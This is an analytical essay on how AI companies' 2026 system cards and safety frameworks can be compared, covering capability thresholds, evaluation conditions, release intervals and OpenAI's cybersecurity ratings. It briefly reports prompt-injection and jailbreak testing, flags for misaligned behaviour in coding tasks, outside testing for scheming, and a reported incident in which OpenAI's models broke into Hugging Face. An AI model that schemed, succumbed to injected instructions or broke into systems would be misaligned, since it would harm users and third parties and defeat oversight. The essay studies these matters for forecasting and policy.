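OpenAI publishes its Astra card as a web page with a dated change log. As plain text, the card is about 250,000 characters long, compared with about 390,000 for the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card. It opens with its most important finding, that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI, Astra doesn't need step-by-step human direction to discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and turn them into working attacks, provided it has the right tools and access.

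The first time a model crosses a threshold is useful to forecasters because it gives them a date and a definition. But OpenAI's opening overview gives no score, so the overview alone doesn't show whether Astra barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it. The date is also that of a report, and OpenAI had been using Astra internally before then.

Most of the many numbers in the card's early sections measure how safely the model behaves rather than how much it can do. Some come from tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to make a model act against its user's wishes. Robustness to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly an eighteenfold reduction. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned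 behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The intervals don't correct for how OpenAI chose the prompts. Attacking programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to look weak on this test, and some of Astra's lead may come from that choice. OpenAI also took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to try to account for the possibility that Astra might have learned to resist one particular attacker.

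The company also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones unless they appear in the same table, because its policies, graders and test questions change. It retired two prompt-injection tests because recent models had almost reached the maximum score. The new tests can distinguish recent models better, but they don't continue the old series of results.

OpenAI names Gray Swan, a company that builds automated tools for attacking AI systems, as an outside partner that helped test the model's resistance to prompt injection. This testing does not independently confirm the Critical finding, which rests on the model's ability to attack other systems.

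The card also has a voluntary section on OpenAI's internal use of the model. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards for Astra even before outside release. The company encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. It paused any work that did not meet these rules. The section does not show how much work Astra did inside the company or how much it sped up research.

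### How short can a report be?

In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. Both companies were publishing under the same law within weeks of each other, so his complaint gives some idea of how much the reports vary. But length is a poor guide to compliance, because much of a long Anthropic card is voluntary.

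A longer card is more likely to repeat at least some tests from one model to the next, but a two-page table that always repeated the same ten tests would help a forecaster more.

### Nobody outside knows how many reports there should be

Outsiders need to know how many companies are covered to work out what share have complied. California has no register of covered companies, developers usually don't disclose training compute, and published estimates of who is covered conflict.

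Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also claims that no current model meets the threshold and that current training runs are several orders of magnitude below it. Both statements could be true only if those companies had begun much larger runs than any they had finished. The claim about current runs is also implausible by itself. If the largest runs were even two orders of magnitude below the threshold of 10^26 operations, they would have used 10^24, about what a thousand of the AI chips sold in 2023 could do in a month, and leading developers were using far more than that.

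The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three covered models, from developers "like OpenAI and xAI". It seems to describe an earlier version of the bill, because it says the attorney general can adjust the definition of a large developer, a power that isn't in the final law. Its count is probably out of date too. Anthropic's decision to write a framework for SB 53 is better evidence about Anthropic than either estimate, but it isn't evidence about companies that have said nothing publicly.

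Any compliance rate depends heavily on how many companies are covered, which is uncertain. Frameworks from five companies would mean 100% compliance if only those five were covered, and about 63% if eight were. Counting the models in published cards wouldn't establish that number, since some of the cards may be voluntary.

Alibaba, the Chinese internet group behind the Qwen models, illustrates the difficulty. Its revenue is many times the $500 million limit, so whether it counts as a large frontier developer depends on how much computing it uses to train its models. Suppose it offered Californians a new model with a trillion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. If the model used all its parameters on every token, training would take 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold.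 But many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. If this one used 5%, the total would be 9 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold.

An outsider who knew the model's size and the amount of training text, but not that share, could not tell whether the law applied. Knowing the share would not settle every case either, because later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count, and companies often disclose little about them. A separate legal question is how far California can enforce its law against a company based abroad.

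If no transparency report appeared, Alibaba might have stayed below the threshold, or crossed it and failed to report. The difference matters to forecasters because a strong model trained below the threshold would suggest that developers can now reach high capability with less computing, while one trained above it would suggest that another company has access to computing on the largest scale. New York's list of registered developers may resolve some such cases from January.

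## Can the published risk assessments be compared?

Even a complete set of reports would be hard to turn into a dataset, because companies define their thresholds differently, revise them, and change both their tests and the testing conditions. The best comparisons are usually within a single card, where a company reports results for an old and a new model side by side.

### Thresholds at three companies

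OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has one threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, another for novel ones, and another for automated research. Anthropic calls the first two CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" and, in some areas, lower "tracked" levels.

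| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | High: helps novices "create known biological or chemical threats" | CB-1: helps people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" weapons | Uplift level 1: "additional expected harm at severe scale", from known or novel weapons |
| Novel weapons | Critical: helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | CB-2: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | No separate level |
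| Hacking | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Apparently no threshold in this policy | Uplift level 1: "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe harm |
| AI research | High: like a "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher. Critical: a new model generation "in 1/5th the wall-clock time" | "Double the rate of progress", or replacement of all research staff | Acceleration: progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Automation: replacement of any research team |

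OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds for biological and chemical weapons both concern people with basic training and known weapons, but OpenAI's wording covers only creating the weapon, while Anthropic's also requires help with deploying it. A model that could teach a biology graduate to grow a dangerous pathogen but not to spread it would arguably have reached High but not CB-1.

The companies also measure the model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with what people could do with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, which no test of a model can measure directly. The level also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI only studies as a "research category" and sets no thresholds for.

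The thresholds for novel weapons differ more. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on what a model lets an expert do, while Anthropic's CB-2 depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Suppose a model helped a leading virologist design a new pathogen, but a team without the virologist would still fail. OpenAI could call that model Critical, while Anthropic could reasonably find that it hadn't reached CB-2. A model also reaches Critical at OpenAI if it is connected to laboratory equipment and makes a "regulated or novel" biological threat without human intervention, so making a known, regulated pathogen this way would qualify.

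Google DeepMind also has two levels for these weapons, but they don't match OpenAI's two. Its tracked level is below its critical level and covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". A spreadsheet that coded each company's levels as 1 and 2 would therefore wrongly treat them as equivalent.

Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has a hacking threshold that clearly matches OpenAI's Critical level, which GPT-6 Astra reached. Google DeepMind has a single level, and its wording doesn't show whether a model would reach it at about OpenAI's High level, at Critical, or somewhere in between. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, but the Opus 5.5 card reports its hacking findings mostly relative to Anthropic's earlier models.

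The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticises OpenAI's High level for hacking as vague. It points out that the wording emphasises automation, though a model might make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. Such a model would probably reach Google DeepMind's level, because that level depends on added harm, however the harm comes about.

### Twofold, fivefold and "substantially"

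AI research is the only area in which two of the companies give a numerical threshold. Anthropic's threshold requires the rate of progress in AI capabilities to double. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model improvement (for example, from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A forecaster might want to put the two numbers on one scale, with Anthropic's at 2 and OpenAI's at 5.

This is only roughly right. OpenAI measures how long it takes to produce a new generation of model, and the acceleration must last for several months. Anthropic measures aggregate capabilities and compares their current rate of improvement with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

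To show what doubling the rate of progress means, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. Anthropic adds that doubling the rate of progress isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its output.

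Suppose AI tools had tripled the pace of progress at all three companies since 2024. If Anthropic uses the 2024 pace as its baseline, that would meet its condition, but it would fall short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so outsiders couldn't tell how it would decide.

All three companies also have a threshold for full automation of research, with different cost conditions. Anthropic's covers a system that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Google DeepMind's requires "approximately comparable" costs. A system that did the work for three times the price would probably meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's threshold, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", has no cost condition.

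OpenAI's High level for AI research has no current equivalent at Anthropic. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level research work, which had at least a similar purpose. Anthropic now says that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

### How much harm counts, and who decides

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses SB 53's cutoffs of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in its main policy. OpenAI sets its thresholds to catch "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and leaves legal definitions to its compliance documents.

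OpenAI has a compliance document too. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds. So OpenAI, like Anthropic, now has one document for the law and another for its own decisions. If a model made an attack that kills 200 people more likely, the law would count the risk, but the model might not reach any of OpenAI's thresholds. (OpenAI says its other safety work covers many smaller harms.)

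The three companies could reach different decisions even if they used identical definitions, because they all rely on judgement to apply them. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its old threshold for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

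The companies also announce different kinds of conclusion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out, based on tests and expert assessments, that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model did meet the threshold. Anyone using these announcements as data should record "cannot rule out" separately from "has reached", because a cautious company may say "cannot rule out" long before a less cautious one, even if their models are equally capable.

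### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026. The largest change was a complete rewrite on 24 February. Before then, crossing a threshold obliged the company to adopt a specified set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level. Anthropic now sets out the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, and uses the old levels only to describe safeguards already in place. Forecasters who used the levels as a rough record of capability can't continue that series.

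The rewrite also means that findings that sound alike may not be comparable. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed "AI R&D-4", the threshold for automating entry-level research. In September, it found that Claude Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing the company's scientists and engineers. The September threshold was much higher, so Opus 5.5 might well have crossed the February threshold, and the later finding wouldn't show it.

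Anthropic then changed the definition of automated research twice more. In April, it clarified that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without the tools, and they brought it back to normal, AI would be doubling the pace of research but overall progress would not have sped up. This is a defensible choice for a company worried about runaway acceleration, but many forecasters would care more that AI had doubled the pace.

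These revisions probably came in 2026 because models were getting close to the thresholds. Vague wording does little harm while every model is far below a threshold, but once a model gets close, the company has to decide exactly what the words mean, and finds cases it hadn't thought of. Anthropic says this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also revised its threshold for novel weapons in May, while it was deciding whether its strongest models had reached that threshold. Breaks in the data series are therefore likely to cluster around threshold crossings, which are the events forecasters most want to date.

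OpenAI's thresholds have changed less. The current version of the Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI was still using its definition of Critical in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's High rating for cybersecurity and Astra's Critical rating are therefore based on the same wording. They are the closest thing in the published documents to a consistent series across thresholds, though there are only two of them.

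OpenAI's framework may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting it after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. In the breach, which happened in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new safety reviews before a model can move from research to internal use and then to release. But as of early December, OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new version of the framework itself.

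The previous rewrite shows how much such a revision can disrupt comparisons over time. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels, from Low to Critical. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored Medium or lower after safeguards. In 2025 the company dropped the two lower levels, and it now applies High and Critical to a model's capabilities before safeguards. It also split the old "model autonomy" category, keeping thresholds for self-improvement and moving long-range autonomy and self-replication to the research categories.

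Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also dropped its promise not to release any model above medium risk. While the promise held, a model's release was some evidence that OpenAI had rated it medium risk or below, but forecasters now have to find the rating itself.

Google DeepMind has changed its levels too. In September 2025 it announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its critical levels (Google DeepMind, 2025), and on 17 April 2026 it added the tracked levels. The critical levels remain, but a count of how many levels Google's models had reached could rise in April without any change in the models. The company also sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. If a model sets off an alert and the company finds that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold. So a record of alerts, if Google DeepMind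 published one, wouldn't be a consistent series either.

### Tests that wear out

Companies also replace tests when models get close to the maximum score, as OpenAI did with two of its prompt injection tests. Keeping an old test would continue the series of scores, but the scores would stay near the maximum even if the models kept improving.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example in which two versions of the same test led to different comparisons between models. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the research organisation SecureBio, tests whether models can find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version,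 in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%.

A forecaster with only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have hit the ceiling of the easier version. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. Still, o3's nine-percentage-point lead appeared only when the answer format changed. Anyone who compared o1's 59% with o3's 44%, both reported under the same test name, would have concluded that the newer model was much worse.

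### How test conditions move a score

A score depends on many conditions, including the answer format, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts, and whether its safeguards are on. Suppose a company tests a model on a set of equally hard hacking exercises. In one attempt, the model has a 5% chance of solving an exercise if it can only write text, and 20% if it can also run its own code. With safeguards on, it refuses half the exercises outright, and its chances on the rest are unchanged.

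If the company counts an exercise as solved when any of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the chance of solving it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. The same model could then get any of these scores:

| Conditions | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, one attempt | 5% | 2.5% |
| Text only, ten attempts | 40% | 20% |
| Can run code, one attempt | 20% | 10% |
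| Can run code, ten attempts | 89% | 45% |

The right score to use depends on who is using the model. The 89% score is the most relevant for a serious attacker who can try repeatedly and may find a way around the safeguards, while 10% is closer for an ordinary customer who asks once. But if a company reported 10% for one model and 89% for the next, the whole increase could come from the test conditions.

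Even a reader who knew the conditions couldn't reliably convert one score into another. Suppose half the exercises were impossible for the model and it had a 40% chance of solving each of the others. With code and no safeguards, it would still solve 20% of the exercises in one attempt. With ten attempts it would solve only about 50%, compared with 89% if all the exercises were equally hard. To convert the scores, a reader would need the results for each exercise, which companies seldom publish.

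Changes in a company's own methods can have a similar effect. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its dangerous-capability tests had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But if the next round of tests included those techniques, some of any rise in scores could have come from better testing.

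Google DeepMind tries to test a model with the kinds of tools and computing that people are likely to use with it. This makes sense for judging risk, because attackers will use the best tools they can find. But the tools improve every year, so a series of such scores would reflect progress in both the models and the tools. That may be enough for forecasting overall danger, but measuring progress in the models alone would require holding the tools fixed.

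### What systematic reviews have found

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi et al., 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of biological and chemical capabilities. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to perform, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. One criterion is whether a report gives a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, and another is whether it states which safeguards were on during the test.

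Reed and two colleagues, who had all worked on the checklist, used it to score three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For most tests, two analysts scored the report independently. The three authors then settled disagreements together and sent the results to the companies for comment.

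Even the best-reported tests missed about half of the checklist's criteria. OpenAI's report at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Taking the best result for each criterion, the three reports together at least partially satisfied 16 of 23 criteria and fully satisfied eight.

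The companies could have improved their risk assessments a good deal by copying each other. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without confidence intervals. A reader needs both to judge whether a model is better than human experts.

All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers got the model to perform, or specific results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. The second omission is the most serious for trend data, because scores can change so much with the attempts, tools and prompting used.

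Comparisons between models and people can also mix test conditions. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But they note that the experts took the harder version of the virology test, while the model took the easier one. The model therefore probably did worse against the experts on that test than the chart suggests.

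The study covered only three reports, which the authors chose from companies already at the forefront of this kind of reporting, so the industry's average score was probably lower. The reports also came out before the checklist existed and well before SB 53 took effect. The authors had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The three reports' scores are a useful baseline for judging the 2026 system cards, but they aren't evidence about what those cards contain.

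METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the companies' policies, not their test reports. One edition records which of several elements appear in the policies of 12 companies. All 12 policies cover who is accountable and how the company will update the policy. Nine cover how often the company will test its models, eight include conditions for halting development plans, and seven cover capability elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do.

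These counts show whether a policy addresses a subject, not whether two policies treat it the same way. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all count as addressing elicitation, but they could still make different numbers of attempts. SB 53 requires a framework to address ten subjects, so it will probably raise counts like these towards 100% for covered companies, but this wouldn't make the companies' scores any more comparable.

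### The case for letting tests vary

Anthropic has given the fullest defence of changing the tests. When it dropped its list of prespecified tests in October 2024, it argued that such tests may miss new risks or trigger warnings well below the level that matters. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

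The virology test supports this argument. If a regulator had made the single-answer version the standard in early 2025, every company would have reported comparable scores, and those scores might have hidden the difference between o1 and o3. A fixed test also gives companies a reason to train their models for it, which could raise scores without making the models much more capable in practice.

But Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback, since one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The argument for flexibility is about which tests to run, so it doesn't justify leaving out the number of attempts or the error range. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the same facts about whichever test a company chooses, and expect to revise the list of facts as the science improves.

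Companies may have better reasons to withhold some details of their methods. Reed and colleagues accept that a full description of how testers drew out a model's abilities could help attackers or reveal commercially valuable information. They suggest that the company show these details to an independent third party, which could then publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice. That would give outsiders more confidence in each score, but they still couldn't adjust for differences in method between scores unless the third party also disclosed what had changed.

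## Which trends can a forecaster measure from the filings?

A forecaster can probably track five series from the published documents: release dates, the number of covered models, the outside evaluators that companies name, revisions to their frameworks, and the capability thresholds they say their models have reached. Each series needs a written coding rule precise enough that two people reading the same document would record the same thing. Release dates are the easiest to record, but a forecaster can learn little about capability from them. Threshold declarations are the most informative, but each company has made only a few.

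### Release dates and intervals

A forecaster can record the first day any outside customer could use a model, and whether the company rated it above all its earlier releases. The comparison matters because companies publish cards for cheaper and updated models as well as for their best ones.

OpenAI published at least five cards between late April and early September 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) on 5 May and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated versions of that model, followed on 6 August, and the Astra card on 3 September. The cards came out an average of 33 days apart. But GPT-5.5 Instant was a default model for everyday chats, and OpenAI found that the August update had similar capabilities to the July version. Without those two cards, the intervals are 77 and 56 days,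 and the average doubles to about 67. Two intervals are too few to show that releases are speeding up.

The rule changes the result even more for Anthropic, which published six cards between 28 May and 22 September, one every 23 days on average. Only two clearly introduced a model better than any Anthropic had released before: the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the 1 September card for their successors. Counting only those two cards leaves a single interval of two to three months.

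The main source of bias is that companies choose when to release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, so the 56 days before that release include time spent on safety work. If more dangerous models need longer preparation, releases could slow down even as capabilities improve faster.

### Number of covered models

A strict count would include only separately trained models that their developers identify as frontier models under either law. Very few would qualify, because developers don't have to say which of their cards the law required. A looser count would include every card from a company that is almost certainly covered. By that count, Anthropic published at least eight cards and OpenAI at least seven between early February and late September, or about two a month combined.

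A forecaster can check such a count against *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Kumar and Manning. They estimated how much computing will be available for training and running AI models, then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their 90% confidence intervals for the end of 2028 are 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations and 103 to 306 above 10^25.

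If Anthropic and OpenAI together keep publishing two cards a month from 2026 through 2028, they will publish 72, which is well inside the forecast range even without other developers. Counting only cards that describe a newly trained model above the threshold would give 24 if a third of the cards qualified. Counting models instead of cards would give 216 if every card covered three, as the GPT-5.6 card does with Sol, Terra and Luna. The totals under these counting rules therefore span a wider range than the forecast.

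Even with a good rule, the filings could show only that the forecast was too low. They leave out unreleased models and models from developers outside the two states' jurisdiction, so a count of confirmed frontier models would be a minimum. A count above 148 before the end of 2028 would put the true total above the forecast range, but with a count of 30, the true total could still be anywhere in the range. The count would also have to include models trained before 2026, which the forecast covers but California's reporting rules mostly don't.

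Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models each year will be trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute. Their median forecast stays roughly stable at about 15 a year. If this forecast is right, a rise in the number of models above a fixed threshold wouldn't mean that more models were near the frontier. A forecaster can't test the forecast from the filings, because that would require the training compute of both the largest model and the rest.

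### Outside evaluators named

For each model, a forecaster could record which organisations tested it, what risk each examined, what access each had, and whether each published its own account. A separate column should list organisations that supplied test questions. SecureBio belongs in both columns for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI uses virology questions that SecureBio wrote, and SecureBio also tested pre-release versions of the model with the biological content filters off.

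OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) names two outside evaluators. The security company Irregular tested the model's hacking skills, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested it for sabotage and scheming. Tracking the number of outside evaluators named in each report would be nearly meaningless, because it would count Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests of Astra the same as METR's ten-day study of Opus 5.5.

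The evaluators' findings are more useful. Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge and compared it with two models from the previous generation:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

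These results show no clear advance over the previous generation, although GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The model also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The comparison is rough because Irregular seems to have run at least one of the older models with different software. Still, a forecaster who recorded only Irregular's name would miss the best outside evidence of how much the model improved on its predecessors.

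SB 53 itself biases counts of third-party evaluators. Since January, it has required large developers to summarise third-party involvement, so companies may name more evaluators in 2026 than in 2025 without having commissioned more testing.

### Framework revisions

A forecaster should save every version of a company's framework, record its date, and note whether the company changed a threshold, an assessment method, a safeguard or only the wording. Changes to thresholds and methods can make earlier and later figures in other data series impossible to compare. The record should include voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

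By this rule, Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while OpenAI has published no new version of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. OpenAI still changed its assessments over that period, so the counts don't show that its assessments were more stable. It introduced a hacking test called Cyber Range in April 2025, then added scenarios in August and November 2025 and February 2026. In July 2025 it rebuilt its set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and by July 2026 it had replaced that set with 63 harder exercises. OpenAI didn't have to revise the framework to make any of these changes, so the main bias in this series is that it misses changes in practice.

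### Thresholds declared reached

Each entry should give the company, risk area, framework version, model, date, and one of three findings: the model is below the company's threshold, the company cannot rule out that the model has reached it, or the model has reached it. Companies define their thresholds differently, so a forecaster should keep a separate series for each company.

OpenAI has made enough declarations to show how quickly a rating reaches cheaper models. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. It gave GPT-5.5 Instant the same rating 89 days later, on 5 May, a first for its Instant models. In July it extended the rating to GPT-5.6 Luna, its fastest and most cost-efficient model.

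However, OpenAI seems to have become more cautious in applying the rating, even though the written definition hasn't changed. In February, OpenAI said a model had to do well on all three of its main hacking tests to be rated High, and that earlier models had fallen short on at least one. In August, it treated the updated GPT-5.6 Luna as High although the model scored below the High threshold on one of those tests, CVE-Bench, so Luna might not have received the rating under the February standard. This makes the 89-day figure less reliable too, since some of the apparent spread to cheaper models could come from OpenAI's increased caution.

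The consequences of a rating could also affect when a company announces it. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a High model, but a Critical model also needs them during development. Declaring a model Critical can therefore interrupt OpenAI's own research, which gives the company a reason to be more certain before doing so.

### From High to Critical at OpenAI

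The full record doesn't support the conclusion that OpenAI's models climb one cybersecurity level about every seven months. A forecaster might infer that rate from two announcements made 208 days apart. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, and announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

The record starts before February. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* and wrote that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It also rated the next Codex model below High in the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*.

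| Date | Model | OpenAI's finding on cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High |
| Between November and February | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cannot rule out High |
| Between February and April | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Treated as High |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | Treated as High |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, below Critical |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (update) | High, below Critical |
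| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra | Cannot rule out Critical |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Reached Critical |

The 208 days separate two different kinds of finding. In February, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex was High and that it was applying the label as a precaution. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* (2026) likewise called the label "a conservative deployment posture". OpenAI made the matching statement about Critical on 7 August, 183 days after the February statement, when it announced that it could not rule out that level for Astra.

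Those dates are when OpenAI announced its findings, not when its models gained the abilities. A crossing happened at some point between the last assessment below a level and the first at or above it. If OpenAI had published nothing between February and August, a forecaster would know only that the Critical crossing fell somewhere in those 183 days. A test published in July narrows the period to the 29 days between 9 July and 7 August. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit flaws in widely used, well-protected software, giving it a large amount of computing for each attempt. The model found promising flaws but could not produce a working exploit of critical severity.

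A forecaster should use a later assessment to narrow the period only if the model was more capable than the last one. OpenAI rated the August update of GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because its measured capabilities were similar to those of the July model, so the result adds no information about when better models crossed that threshold. It therefore doesn't justify narrowing the period to a single day, from 6 to 7 August.

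The period for High is longer, from some time in November 2025 to 5 February 2026. The time between the two crossings is therefore at least 154 days (5 February to 9 July) and at most 279 days (the start of November to 7 August), though the GPT-5.2-Codex result would shorten the maximum somewhat. The record supports a range of about five to nine months, rather than the single figure of 208 days.

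That range is based on when OpenAI could no longer rule out each level. The range for reaching them is wider, because GPT-5.3-Codex may have fallen short of High. In its July card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol "has High cybersecurity capability, as the models before it", without the caveat it gave in February. If GPT-5.3-Codex did fall short, OpenAI's models could have reached High as late as a few months before July, or even with GPT-5.6 itself. The gap between reaching High and reaching Critical could then be anywhere from a few days to ten months.

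All these ranges also assume that the models OpenAI had assessed publicly were its best. Astra may have been in development in July, and the July result for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show what Astra could do then. The dates are firmer for models available to customers, because OpenAI released its first Critical model on 3 September and the best model it had released before that was below Critical. The documents give only the latest date by which OpenAI's best internal model had reached Critical.

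Even exact dates wouldn't produce a growth rate, because High and Critical only rank models, and nobody has measured how far apart the two levels are. Critical is also OpenAI's top level, so there is no third level whose date a forecaster could predict from the first two.

The gap doesn't apply to other risks either. OpenAI was treating its most capable models as High in biology by August 2025, when it released GPT-5. A year later, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the Critical mark on both biology tests OpenAI ran for that level. Two data points from one company on one risk can help date events at that company, but they can't establish how fast the industry is moving.

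### The scores behind the labels

Cyber Range comes closer to a usable numerical series because OpenAI publishes whether each model passed each scenario. A scenario is a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish, and the model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80% in February and 76.9% in August, though its result on every shared scenario was the same. OpenAI had dropped two of the 15 scenarios, both of which GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. A forecaster can repair this series break by removing the same two scenarios from the February results:

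| Model | Scenarios passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 7 of 13 | 54% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 of 13 | 46% |
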